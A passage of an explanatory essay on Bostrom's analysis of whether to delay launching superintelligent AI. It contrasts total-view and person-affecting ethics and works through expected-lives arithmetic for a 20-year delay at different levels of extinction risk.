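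The total view leads to the opposite conclusion. Even if humanity never leaves Earth, 10^16 people could still live here. One per cent of that is 10^14, more than 80,000 times the 1.2 billion lost to the delay.

Common sense is harder to apply. People who die of old age during the delay die as people always have, and we don't normally accuse drug regulators of killing patients when they ask for another trial. We would, however, say that a company had killed people if it launched an AI that wiped out humanity. But if a cure for old age were already sitting in a warehouse, many people would find it monstrous to keep it there for 20 years to avoid a 1 per cent risk. So the answer may depend on whether we think of the AI as a medicine we already have or as one that somebody hopes to invent.

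Bostrom has long known that these two ways of counting give different answers. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, the person-affecting perspective "favors speed" because advanced technology might save people now alive. When a reader complained in 2026 that people would quote the new paper as support for acceleration, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or is the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

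The size of the danger can matter as much as the moral theory. Suppose the 20-year delay would cut the risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. About 6.8 billion of the people now alive would still be alive at the later launch, and the lower risk would save 1.36 billion of them in expectation. The other 1.2 billion would die during the delay. Each of them would have had a 70 per cent chance of being saved by an immediate launch, so the delay would lose 840 million lives in expectation. Someone who believes those numbers can support a very long delay without counting future people. But someone who thinks the risk is only 2 per cent to begin with can't justify the delay by present lives alone, because even removing the risk completely would save at most 160 million people.
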